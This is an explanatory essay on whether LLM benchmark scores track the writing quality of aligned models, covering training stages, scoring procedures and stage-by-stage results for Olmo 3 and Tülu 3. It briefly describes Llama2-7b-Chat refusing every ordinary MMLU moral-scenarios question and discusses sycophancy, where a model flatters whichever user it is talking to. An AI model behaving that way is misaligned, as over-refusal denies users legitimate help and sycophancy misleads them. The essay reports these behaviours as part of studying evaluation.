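# Whether benchmark scores track the generation quality of aligned language models

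## The stages of training and the two kinds of evaluation

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. People use these programs to draft letters, explain things, write code and give advice, but researchers and developers mostly compare them by their published benchmark scores. A benchmark score is a model's average mark on a fixed set of questions, graded by a fixed rule.

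A common view is roughly that a model gains most of what benchmarks measure early in training, and that a later stage, alignment, changes how it writes in ways the scores don't reflect. If this view is right, someone who picks a model by its scores learns little about the text it will produce. Testing the view requires checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved after each stage of training, and the leading laboratories do not release theirs. Most of the stage-by-stage evidence therefore comes from open models with 7 to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It is uncertain how much of this evidence applies to the strongest commercial systems.

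### From web text to assistant

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data and checkpoints from every stage of training. The smaller of the family's two Instruct models, with 7 billion parameters, is convenient to follow through these stages. It answers directly, without first writing out long reasoning.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes about 5.9 trillion tokens of text, and at each position the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This objective does not distinguish good answers from bad ones. Web pages make up 76 percent of the text, academic PDFs 14 percent and computer code about 7 percent. Two shorter rounds with the same objective follow, one of 100 billion tokens weighted towards maths, code and question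 answering, and one of 50 billion tokens with many long documents. The result is the base model. The 100-billion-token round includes some instructions and worked reasoning, so the distinction between a base model and its successors is not entirely clear.

A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and some facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B is the same base model after the further training described in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). It also named Bush, but stopped after two sentences, adding only the dates of his two terms.

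Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for much of the change from a base model to one that replies to prompts. The model trains on example prompts paired with written answers. It again learns to predict the next token, this time in the answer, and so comes to imitate answers of that kind. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B goes through SFT twice, first on about 2.27 million examples with the reasoning written out, then on another 2.15 million without it. Other language models wrote a large part of these answers.

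Preference training instead takes two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 for InstructGPT. People rank several responses from the SFT model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. According to *Lecture 1*, part of the course that accompanies Lambert's book, SFT teaches a question-and-answer format, whereas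 preference training modifies completions as a whole.

Olmo 3 uses DPO on about 260,000 pairs of responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how they were made. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, because the developers assumed that a big model writes better than a small one. For another 125,000, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 are conversations of several turns. People did not choose between the answers themselves, so human taste influences the data indirectly, through the models that wrote or judged the responses.

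The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues introduced with Tülu 3. In Olmo 3's version, the model generates a group of responses to each prompt, a checker scores them, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. The checker compares the final answer with a reference for maths problems and runs tests for code. For an instruction such as "write exactly three paragraphs", it counts the paragraphs. However, about 50,000 of the roughly 172,000 prompts in the Instruct models' data for this stage are general chat, where a program can't check the responses. Another language model scores these from 0 to 1, sometimes with a reference answer and sometimes without, so this part of Olmo 3's RLVR is closer to preference training.

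### A score and a piece of writing

MMLU, a typical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions, each with one correct option, in 57 subjects from law to chemistry. The finished Olmo 3 Instruct 7B scores 69.1, meaning it answers roughly 69 percent of them correctly. How evaluators extract an answer from the model's text and mark it can affect the score, but they always have an answer key to mark against.

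Some prompts have no answer key. For example, a user might explain that a colleague presented the user's analysis as her own in a meeting, and ask for help with an email that raises the matter without damaging their working relationship. A good response might offer a short draft that is firm about the facts and charitable about motives, and might suggest talking in person first. A poor one might run to a page, accuse the colleague, or invent details of the meeting. Two sensible readers could rank the same two drafts in opposite orders without either being wrong. A model's generation quality is how well it responds to requests like this one.

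Evaluators usually measure generation quality by comparing two models. Both models respond to the same prompts, a judge picks the better response each time, and the share of comparisons that a model wins is its win rate. If a judge prefers model A's response to model B's on 130 of 200 prompts, A's win rate against B is 65 percent. The judge may be a person or another language model (an LLM judge). The win rate depends on the opponent, the judge and the set of prompts. It does not measure how much better the winning responses were, or whether either model's responses were any good.

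Win rates are easy to confuse with benchmark scores because the two are often reported together. Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, for example, scores 40.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 69.1 on MMLU in the same table. The 40.9 is a win rate: an LLM judge preferred Olmo's responses to those of a fixed reference model about 41 percent of the time, after a correction for the judge's preference for longer responses. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues list the AlpacaEval win rate among Tülu 3's accuracy scores and average them all with equal weights. People also call AlpacaEval a benchmark, and in a loose sense it is one, but the common view is about tests with right answers. That view would be plainly false if "benchmark" included every test with a fixed set of prompts.

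The two kinds of measurement can give conflicting results for the same model. During DPO, Ettinger and colleagues limited how much longer the preferred response could be than the rejected one in their chat data, because models otherwise learn to write at length. The resulting model wrote shorter answers and scored lower on some benchmarks, particularly in competition maths. In the developers' informal "vibe tests", the testers almost uniformly preferred it, and the team kept it despite the lower scores. The testers had built the model themselves, so their preference doesn't measure what users in general want.

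### One response and all the responses

The evaluations discussed so far judge a single response, but some properties are visible only across several responses. Suppose ten people send the request about the colleague and the email, and all ten get good drafts that are nearly identical, with the same opening line, conciliatory tone and offer of a coffee. The model has given everyone the same advice even though several approaches were reasonable, and a user who asks for an alternative gets the first draft back with the words moved around.

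*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a measurement of this kind for Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba. The experiment sampled ten responses to each of 200 questions from both the base and Instruct versions, then grouped together responses that shared much of their wording. The ten responses formed an average of 9.26 groups for the base version and 3.58 for the Instruct version. The paper attributes the difference to alignment. But the Instruct version has been through SFT as well as preference training, so comparing only these two versions does not show which stage caused the difference. More varied responses are also not necessarily better, since at least nine of ten different answers to a factual question are wrong or merely reworded.

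Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, can hide in a similar way. A reply that takes the user's side against the colleague may be fair. The sycophancy becomes visible only when the colleague gives her version of events and the model takes her side too. An ordinary win rate doesn't reveal either problem, because the judge sees only one response from each model per prompt. Generation quality therefore covers both how good single responses are and what they are like as a set, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

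### The view in three claims

The common view is really three claims, and they do not stand or fall together:

1. Pretraining and SFT fix a model's benchmark scores.
2. Alignment changes what the model writes.
3. Benchmarks do not register that change.

Manning, the publisher of Lambert's book, summarises its first chapter as saying that RLHF shapes behaviour and style, while the underlying knowledge comes largely from pretraining. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, attributes knowledge to pretraining, form to SFT and taste to preference training. Lambert himself is more careful, writing that preference training is largely about style but also brings a smaller gain in capabilities.

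The later stages of training probably add little to what a model knows. Training the base model took over 90 percent of the computing power used for Olmo 3, and it is hard to see how 260,000 pairs of responses could teach much chemistry to a model that has already processed nearly 6 trillion tokens. But a later stage could still change a benchmark score by changing how reliably the model gives the answers it knows in a form that the marking procedure accepts. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues attributed many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to models that did not follow the expected format or fell into repetition.

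The least contested claim is that alignment changes the writing. Lambert prints two answers from Tülu 3 70B to the question of what RLHF is, one after SFT and one after DPO. The information is similar, but the DPO answer is longer, with numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. A marker who checked only whether the definition was right would pass both answers, which is the kind of case people have in mind when they argue that benchmarks miss the change. However, this is only one prompt, and a new layout is about the mildest change alignment could make to an answer.

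Whether benchmarks miss such changes is harder to say, partly because they can fail in two ways. A score could stay the same while the writing changes, or it could move in the wrong direction. Lambert quotes a note about Alibaba's early Qwen models, whose developers found that DPO improved human preference results but lowered benchmark results. This finding counts against the view that pretraining and SFT determine the scores, and also against using scores as a guide to what people like. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) tries to close this gap by altering existing benchmarks until they predict preferences better.

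The meaning of "aligned" has also shifted. In early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, discussion of training beyond pretraining was mostly about RLHF, and soon about DPO as well. An aligned model was one trained with either method. By the end of 2025, Willison (2025) was quoting the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's judgment that RLVR had become "the de facto new major stage" of training. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, found that essentially every major developer had released a reasoning model, one that writes out its working before it answers, after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek showed what RLVR could do with its model R1. Some pipelines now omit preference training, and *What Broke & Why* describes this as common in work on reasoning and agents. A model from such a pipeline is not aligned in the older sense.

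Whether alignment includes RLVR matters most for the claim that scores are fixed early. RLVR trains a model on maths problems with reference answers and on code with tests, and maths and coding benchmarks consist of very similar tasks. If alignment includes RLVR, it will almost certainly change those scores, so the claim is hardly worth testing. The claim is worth testing for preference training alone. For a model like Olmo 3, that means comparing the checkpoint after SFT with the checkpoint after DPO, before RLVR begins.

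## How a benchmark turns a model's output into a score

Comparing a model's scores after SFT and after DPO is only informative if the scoring works equally well on both checkpoints, which isn't guaranteed. An evaluator has to use the model's probabilities to determine its answer and mark it right or wrong, and the standard procedures can give the same model very different scores on the same questions.

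Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a public leaderboard on which Meta's LLaMA models scored well below the MMLU figures in Meta's own paper. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how Hugging Face then ran three MMLU scoring programs on the same models. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 and 63.6 percent with two of them and 48.8 percent with a January 2023 version of the third. The third program also placed Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B, while the other two placed it below. Both are base models, so alignment can't explain these differences. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues found in *When Benchmarks are Targets* that small changes, such as reordering the options or changing how the answer is selected, moved models by up to eight places in a ranking.

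### Ranking the options by likelihood

One procedure never asks the model to write anything. The evaluator takes the question as a prompt $x$, appends each answer option in turn, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each token of the option. Multiplying these gives the probability that the model would continue with exactly that option. The products are tiny, so evaluators add logarithms instead. For an option $y$ of $\ell$ tokens, the log-likelihood is

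$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

The option with the highest value counts as the model's answer. Each token contributes a negative number, so long options tend to lose. A common correction is to divide by the number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\,\mathcal{L}(y \mid x).$$

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for its 1,500 graduate-level maths questions, so that an option like "(0,0)" has no built-in advantage over "no stationary points". But models split text into tokens differently, so two models that assign the same probability to every option can get different normalised scores. According to EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization*, this is why the non-profit's widely used scoring software, the LM Evaluation Harness, divides by the option's length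 in bytes. The harness reports the result as "acc_norm", next to the uncorrected "acc". Raimondi and colleagues used the harness but print the per-token formula, so it isn't clear which correction their figures include.

### Reading the first token

If the options have letters, the evaluator can put all of them in the prompt, end it with "Answer:", and compare the probabilities that the next token is A, B, C or D. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, scores models this way. The method takes little compute because the model processes each question only once, but it ignores every other token the model might have produced. In an example from Hugging Face, the model's most likely next word was "Zygote", which was not an option, but the model still got the mark because the correct letter was the most probable of the four.

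Ranking single letters by log-likelihood is the same as comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them. EleutherAI later changed the MMLU task in its evaluation harness to resemble the original method, so the log-likelihood scores a paper reports on MMLU may be based on the letters rather than the full answers.

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, describe two ways that scoring answers by first-token probabilities fails. The model may be about to begin a sentence such as "I believe the answer is A", so the probabilities of the letters at the first position mean little. It may also be about to use a letter as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C".

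### Extracting an answer from text

In the third procedure, the model writes a response and a program searches it for an answer, usually with a regular expression (a pattern to look for in text). Evaluators differ in how strictly they require a particular format. Raimondi and colleagues required the commercial models in their comparison to give a number inside a particular tag, and marked any other format as wrong.

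Extracting the answer from a model's response also introduces errors. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested several extractors on models' responses to opinion-survey questions. Simple string matching identified the chosen option in 55 percent of the responses, while a language model fine-tuned for the task did so in 99 percent.

### One question under each procedure

Suppose the question is why ice floats on water, and option B is correct. The numbers below are invented, and each word counts as one token. The likelihood columns come from a prompt containing only the question, and the last column comes from a prompt that also lists the options.

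| Option | Tokens | Log-likelihood, summed | Log-likelihood per token | Probability of the letter as first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. It is colder | 3 | −6.0 | −2.0 | 0.11 |
| B. It is less dense than liquid water | 7 | −8.4 | −1.2 | 0.06 |
| C. It contains trapped salt | 4 | −10.0 | −2.5 | 0.01 |
| D. It repels water | 3 | −8.1 | −2.7 | 0.01 |

The model picks A and fails if the evaluator compares summed log-likelihoods, but it picks B and passes if the evaluator compares log-likelihoods per token. It also picks A and fails if the evaluator compares only the probabilities of the letters as the first token. Yet 81 percent of the probability at that position belongs to other tokens, such as "Ice" and "The", and some of A's share comes from sentences like "A solid floats when...". If the evaluator has the model write an answer, it produces "Ice floats because it is less dense than liquid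 water, so the answer is B." A program that looks for a letter after "the answer is" passes this answer, but one that accepts only a bare letter fails it.

Likelihood ranking doesn't have the model generate any text. The first-token method uses only the model's probabilities for the first token of its response. Extraction starts from a full response but keeps only the letter B, so the score would be the same if the response were curt, condescending, a page too long or muddled in its explanation of density.

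### Counting several attempts

For code, an evaluator can run the model's program against tests, and may allow more than one attempt. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Generating exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators generate a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

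The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts in which every attempt failed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts in a set fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the fraction equals $(1-p)^k$ on average and the estimator is unbiased. Substituting c/n for p gives $1-(1-c/n)^k$, which is too low on average when k is above 1. With 3 correct attempts out of 10, the unbiased estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92, while the substitution gives 0.83. The benchmark score is the average of the unbiased estimates over all problems.

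For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the share of attempts that are correct. A larger k favors a model whose attempts differ from one another, which matters in comparisons of base and aligned models. The tests execute the whole program, but the score depends only on whether it passes. Readable code, helpful comments and the explanation around the code don't affect it. When k is above 1, a failed attempt isn't penalized if another of the k attempts passes, although a user who asks once might well receive the failed one.

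### When the letter and the text disagree

The first-token method suited base models, which often couldn't follow an instruction to answer in a given form, but it suited early chat models much less well. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave MMLU questions to four instruction-tuned models (models trained after pretraining to follow instructions, either by SFT alone or with preference training as well). The prompt told the models to give only a single letter. The last column shows how often the first-token answer differed from the answer in the text the model wrote.

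| Model | First-token score | Text score | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b-Inst | 30.2 | 50.8 | 56.8% |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 | 51.4% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 10.2% |

Guessing would score 25, so by first token Gemma looked barely better than a guesser. It usually began its replies by repeating the word "Answer:", which pushed the letter to a later position. Mistral normally began with the letter, and its two scores nearly agree. (*My Answer is C*, by an overlapping team, gives 41.0 for Llama2-7b-Chat's text score, with the same first-token score.)

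These models are old, but newer ones can have the same problem. Cappelletti and colleagues measured a first-token MMLU score of 33.9 for Gemma-2-9B. Without any change to the model's parameters, adding an instruction to the prompt raised the score to 70.2, and starting the model's reply with the fixed phrase "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" raised it to 72.1. The same phrase raised Qwen-2-7B's score only from 68.9 to 69.1, so adding a constant to every model's score would not correct for the effect.

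Scoring a model's text sometimes gives a lower result than scoring its first token. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, apparently because of its safety training, so it failed the subject completely when *My Answer is C* scored its text. The first-token method still read off a letter for each question, so its score didn't reflect a real change in behaviour that a user would notice.

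Some evidence also favours likelihoods. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) varied the persona in the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU questions. Scores varied less under likelihood scoring (average standard deviation 0.013) than under generation (0.020). But when *Look at the Text* added typos or reordered the options, text answers were steadier than first-token answers for every model except Mistral. Both results make sense if likelihoods are stable for models that begin their answers with an option letter and unreliable for other models.

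### Chat templates

The chat template, a fixed set of markers around each user message and reply, is another source of error. Chat models learn to act as assistants with these markers in place, and chat software adds them automatically. An evaluator can leave them out, and the harness does so by default, according to EleutherAI's *Entry Points*.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found an extreme case in September 2026 while training models on new facts. They used MMLU to check that the models kept their general abilities, scoring the options by log-likelihood without a chat template. Google's Gemma4-E2B-it, a small chat model, scored 0.290 before the training, close to chance, and 0.528 after further training on plain text. A second software library reproduced the low score, so a bug is unlikely.

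The new text consisted of statements and questions about facts that change over time, such as which football club a player belonged to in which years, so it is unlikely to have taught the model much of what MMLU tests. Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the original score was low because the chat model was made to continue plain text, and that the training restored its ability to do so. They left that score out of their results table because a before-and-after comparison would be meaningless. The most direct check of their explanation would be to score the original model using its chat template. Under a similar protocol, the same kind of training lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 0.683 to 0.638 rather than raising it.

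Turning the template on can also lower scores. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of all six models tested on a sample of 200 maths questions, usually by a lot. Sometimes the template affects only the size of a result. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how well the likelihoods of Qwen2.5 models agreed with a reference ordering. The template greatly increased the margins for two of the instruction-tuned models, but the instruction-tuned models were ahead of their base versions at every size with or without it.

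### How an artefact passes for an effect of alignment

Suppose a researcher gives a base model and its aligned version the same plain prompt, ending in "Answer:", and compares their first-token scores. The base model continues with a letter, as exam questions on the web do. The aligned model has been trained to open with a sentence, so its score is lower, and the researcher reports an alignment tax, a loss of benchmark performance caused by alignment. Alignment did cause the drop in a sense, because it changed how replies begin. But it may not have reduced the model's knowledge, and a user who asked the model the question would still get the right answer.

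The mistake is easy to make because giving every model the same prompts seems fair. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) deliberately used identical prompts for its base and instruction-tuned models. It then retested 21 of the tuned models with their own templates, because the identical prompts could have put those models at a disadvantage.

The scoring method can also make a tuned model look better than it is. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 open models on ten multiple-choice datasets in two ways. In one, the models had to reply with the correct letter. In the other, each option became a full statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and the model passed if it gave the true statement a higher likelihood per token than the false ones. Instruction-tuned models did much better than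 base models at replying with the letter, but about the same on the statements. Bondielli and colleagues infer that instruction tuning mainly improves how models turn what they have learned into an answer. This seems plausible, but the statement test might miss a real gain in knowledge, because likelihood depends on wording as well as truth, and most models gave their first and second choices nearly equal likelihoods.

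Ordinary likelihood ranking doesn't isolate knowledge either. In a control with 51 of the models, Bondielli and colleagues gave each model the question and all the options in the prompt, then ranked the options by likelihood. Accuracy rose with model size much as it did for written answers.

Preference training can also break a model's answer format. Yamamoto and Kawahara ran standard DPO on a model that had learned the contents of a set of stories, using preference pairs based on factual answers rather than human taste. With the original DPO paper's learning rate, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the stories fell from 56.2 to 47.0 percent. The share of responses containing a readable answer also fell, from 95.4 to 63.9 percent, and Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute part of the lost accuracy to this.

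Scoring both checkpoints in more than one way is a sensible precaution. If a gap between them disappears under a different procedure, it probably came from the format. A gap that remains under several procedures is much harder to dismiss as an effect of the format.

### Formats in current use

Research on open models still relies heavily on likelihoods. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* shows that the harness supports both approaches. Its multiple-choice task type computes a log-probability for each option, while its generation tasks collect text and can filter it with regular expressions. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* used only the answer letters to score 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Answer letters are not useful for scoring very small base models. Every model in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with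 Teacher Supervision* (2026) scored at chance on MMLU in that format, so the paper measured how much probability the models gave to the text of the correct answer, in bits per byte.

Benchmarks usually have to score commercial models on their written answers, because developers often don't expose the models' probabilities. EleutherAI's *Chat Templates* notes that likelihood tasks such as MMLU don't run on the chat interfaces that many of these models are offered through. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) had already switched to scoring the letter that a model writes. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark from November, does the same and applies chat templates. It acknowledges that its scores may mix regional knowledge with skill at following instructions, but treats that skill as a minimum requirement for a modern model.

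Some comparisons mix scores from likelihood ranking and extraction. In one table, Raimondi and colleagues list Qwen3-Coder 30B at 89.4 percent, scored by likelihood ranking, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 90.9 percent, scored by extraction. Changing the procedure alone can move a score by 10 or 20 points, so a 1.5-point difference is little evidence that one model is better than the other.

The best-known comparisons of frontier models have largely moved away from multiple choice. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, a maths benchmark and a coding benchmark in version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index. In version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) described in June, the multiple-choice science test GPQA counted for 6 percent of the score. The largest share, 20 percent, went to a test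 of longer work tasks that other models judge. For questions with short open answers, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies that a language model checks whether the answer matches the reference. This checker handles unexpected phrasing far better than a regular expression does, but the rest of the response still doesn't affect the score.

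## Which training stages move which benchmark scores

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Meta proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", the best-known version of the belief that alignment adds little to a model's abilities. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. They counted SFT as part of alignment, so their hypothesis is stronger than the claim that pretraining and SFT together determine a model's scores.

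"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the idea that if alignment mostly teaches format, a few good examples should be enough. The researchers trained the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts with answers, most of them taken from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow or written by the researchers, and did no preference training. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's 43 percent of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65 percent of the time.

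This experiment is good evidence that 1,000 examples can teach a strong base model to write well. It is much weaker evidence about where knowledge comes from, because it measured preferences between responses, not benchmark scores before and after training. DaVinci003 also had a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, did not correlate with the quality of LIMA's responses, so Zhou and colleagues chose the final checkpoint by hand.

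OpenAI made a more direct comparison with GPT-4, also in 2023, by giving the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to the base model and to the model after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model 74.0 percent. Every prompt included worked examples, which showed the expected answer format. But scores on individual exams changed by up to about 12 points in either direction. On a 60-question exam, that is about seven answers, so some of the change is probably chance, but real gains and losses could also cancel out in the average. With only two checkpoints, the comparison can't separate the effect of SFT from that of preference training.

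### Two models after each stage

Open models with published checkpoints allow a finer comparison. The table gives scores for Tülu 3 405B (Lambert et al.) and Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct (Ettinger et al.). The two teams used different prompts and settings, so only the changes within each model are meaningful.

| Benchmark | Tülu SFT | Tülu DPO | Tülu RLVR | Olmo SFT | Olmo DPO | Olmo RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
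| MMLU (general knowledge) | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (facts, many obscure) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 | 69.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder maths) | – | – | – | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
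| AlpacaEval 2 (chat win rate) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Tülu's results fit the common view quite well. PopQA stayed within 0.3 points across all three checkpoints, while DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate by almost 20 points. Lambert and colleagues' overall average (without safety tests) rose from 76.3 to 79.0 at the DPO stage, but AlpacaEval accounts for about four-fifths of that rise. The average of the other eight tests rose only from 82.1 to 82.6.

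The claim that pretraining and SFT determine benchmark scores is false for Olmo, even if "alignment" means preference training alone. DPO alone raised its MATH score by 12 points, nearly tripled its AIME score, and raised its score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, from 30.6 to 51.1. AIME has only 30 problems a year, but Ettinger and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each, and the changes are far too large to be noise.

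RLVR then more than doubled the AIME score, while the AlpacaEval win rate fell by almost 10 points. Anyone who chose between the last two checkpoints by maths score would have picked the one whose chat responses the LLM judge preferred less often.

### The rest of the Olmo family

Olmo 3 also includes reasoning models, called Think, which went through the same three stages. The next table shows how many points each score changed at DPO and then at RLVR.

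| Model | MMLU | PopQA | AIME 2025 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | +2.0, 0.0 | +4.2, −6.6 | +13.2, +12.1 | +21.5, −2.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | +2.9, −1.0 | +4.8, −3.5 | +15.1, +34.6 | +27.5, −9.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | −0.1, +3.0 | +3.9, −1.0 | +5.1, +1.9 | +6.7, +1.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | −0.1, +1.2 | +3.9, −6.1 | +4.5, +7.4 | +9.5, −9.5 |

MMLU never moves by more than 3 points in a stage. PopQA is less stable, which is awkward for the idea that knowledge scores don't change after SFT. It rises by about 4 points at DPO in all four models and falls at RLVR in all four. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated their evaluations, PopQA scores typically varied by less than 0.2 points, so the changes between these checkpoints are real. (Repeating the evaluation doesn't show how much the scores would vary if someone repeated the training.)

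PopQA scores more likely rose after DPO and fell after RLVR because the four models changed how they answer than because they learned obscure facts and then lost them. PopQA's scoring in this test suite appears to look for the reference answer within the response, so a model that guesses more readily, or mentions more candidates, could score higher without knowing more. This is conjecture, but it would explain why scores mostly didn't move on MMLU, where the model has to choose one of the listed options.

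AlpacaEval scores fell at the last training stage in three of the four models. The clearest case is the 32B Think model, because the developers first released it after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and then continued the same run to 2,300. The additional steps lowered AlpacaEval from 74.2 to 69.1, but raised AIME 2025 from 72.5 to 78.1 and IFBench, a test of unfamiliar formatting instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1.

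RLVR doesn't always lower chat win rates. Tülu's rose slightly at that stage, and so did the 7B Think model's. In experiments with the Think model, Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on instruction-following prompts alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores. Adding other kinds of prompts, including chat prompts scored by a language model, kept both high. How much a chat win rate falls therefore depends partly on what else the developers reward.

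### Where the maths gains came from

The Instruct models' low starting point exaggerates their later gains. SFT for the 32B Instruct model began from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which scored 66.2 on AIME 2025. Training on answers without written-out reasoning lowered the score to 8.2. DPO and RLVR then raised it to 57.9, still below the original 66.2.

The model's parameters had already supported a much higher score, so at least part of the gain was probably recovery. Longer responses tend to raise maths scores, and RLVR let the 32B model write up to 16,000 tokens per response. The 32B Think model, which had written long reasoning throughout, gained only 12 points over the two later stages, compared with almost 50 for the Instruct model. The drop from 66.2 to 8.2 is also a reason for caution about the claim, because if SFT can lower a score that far by changing how the model answers,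 the score after SFT is not a good measure of what the model can do.

The preference data are another reason for caution. Preference training usually teaches a model what people like, but about half of the Instruct models' preference pairs, and all of the Think models', rank a 32B model's response above a 0.6B model's. On a maths problem, two such responses often differ in whether the working is competent.

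Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed this recipe in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, arguing that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes. They illustrated this with bold section headings, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used 5.9 times per response on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the paired responses, well past both responses. Training on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1.

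Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference pairs written by weaker models. Before this training, the model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. SFT on the preferred responses lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. On MMLU, SFT lowered the score by 6 points and DPO left it almost unchanged.

In another experiment, each pair contained one of the model's own responses and one from a smaller Llama. Training the model to prefer its own responses raised the average to 64.3, while training it to prefer the smaller model's lowered it to 63.2. The gain therefore came from which response was preferred, not from DPO itself. Geng and colleagues then applied the recipe to Tülu 3's 8B SFT checkpoint, using responses from a 3B model and a 1.5B model. The resulting model matched the finished Tülu 3 8B on an 11-benchmark average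 without help from a stronger model.

Ettinger and colleagues had a similar experience. Further SFT on the 32B model's reasoning made their Think model worse, but pairing the same kind of reasoning with the 0.6B model's made it better. They also tried several sets of preference data on one 7B development checkpoint:

| Preference data | MMLU | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 67.6 | 65.5 | 23.8 |
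| Data from the previous Olmo | 69.4 | 71.3 | 35.2 |
| Updated judge and response models | 67.6 | 72.2 | 47.5 |
| Large-over-small pairs plus judged pairs | 69.4 | 80.0 | 49.8 |

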